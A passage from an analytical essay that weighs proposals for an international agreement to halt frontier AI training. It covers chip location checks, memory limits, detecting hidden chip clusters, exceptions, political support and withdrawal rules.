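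Location checks could support the registry. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Given the speed of light in fiber, a chip whose answer arrives within 2 milliseconds can be no more than about 200 kilometers away. The owner can delay an answer but cannot speed it up. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and manufacturers would have to protect that key.

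Rahman wants a memory limit for unregistered clusters in addition to the processing limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a memory limit in its definition, but an appendix still describes the threshold as processing performance alone, so they may have added the memory limit late. They would also restrict research on decentralized training that could work outside monitored facilities. These restrictions might slow further progress, but researchers have already published the basic methods.

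### Objections and replies

The equipment for pods would cost little compared with the value of the AI that governments would give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice useful abilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the US lead in AI. But they say that many experts see around a 10 percent chance of human extinction from future AI, and that no government would accept such a risk from any other technology. This argument is strong for anyone who accepts the estimate and thinks a halt would greatly reduce the danger, but someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, or expects the halt to fail, could reasonably reject the agreement.

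Accelerators also have many uses that the agreement is not meant to stop. The draft allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, and less intrusive inspections at military sites. With each exception, inspectors must distinguish another kind of work from forbidden training. Scher and colleagues also admit that treating some sites differently might seem unfair.

Another weakness of the plan to let inference continue is that it relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research themselves. If models can, governments would have to monitor what people use them for, which is more intrusive and much harder than watching cables.

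Existing chips are a problem for every version of these proposals. Most have no guarantee processor, and a government could hide some before inspections began. Scher and colleagues would search for them using sales records, electricity data, interviews and intelligence. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 16 H100s need only 24 kilowatts, far too little to show up in satellite images. The draft's limit is therefore well below the size its proposers are confident inspectors could find. They suggest that governments could register the largest clusters first, but concede that this would give cheaters more time to hide the rest.

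Political support is also missing. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise do not assume that governments are willing. Both groups want to prepare the technical means in advance. Scher and colleagues outline a path in which governments first make joint declarations and exchange information, then test verification methods, and only later agree to binding limits. They note that international nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities and use over 1,400 cameras, but acknowledge that such precedents do not prove that their own agreement would work.

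Some critics fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built, and that governments could limit the new powers by law. Their answer on withdrawal is less persuasive. A country that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and would lose the right to operate AI infrastructure. The coalition might enforce this against a small state, but it is hard to see who could enforce it against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each of these two countries permanently disable the other's clusters, but do not include them in the draft agreement.
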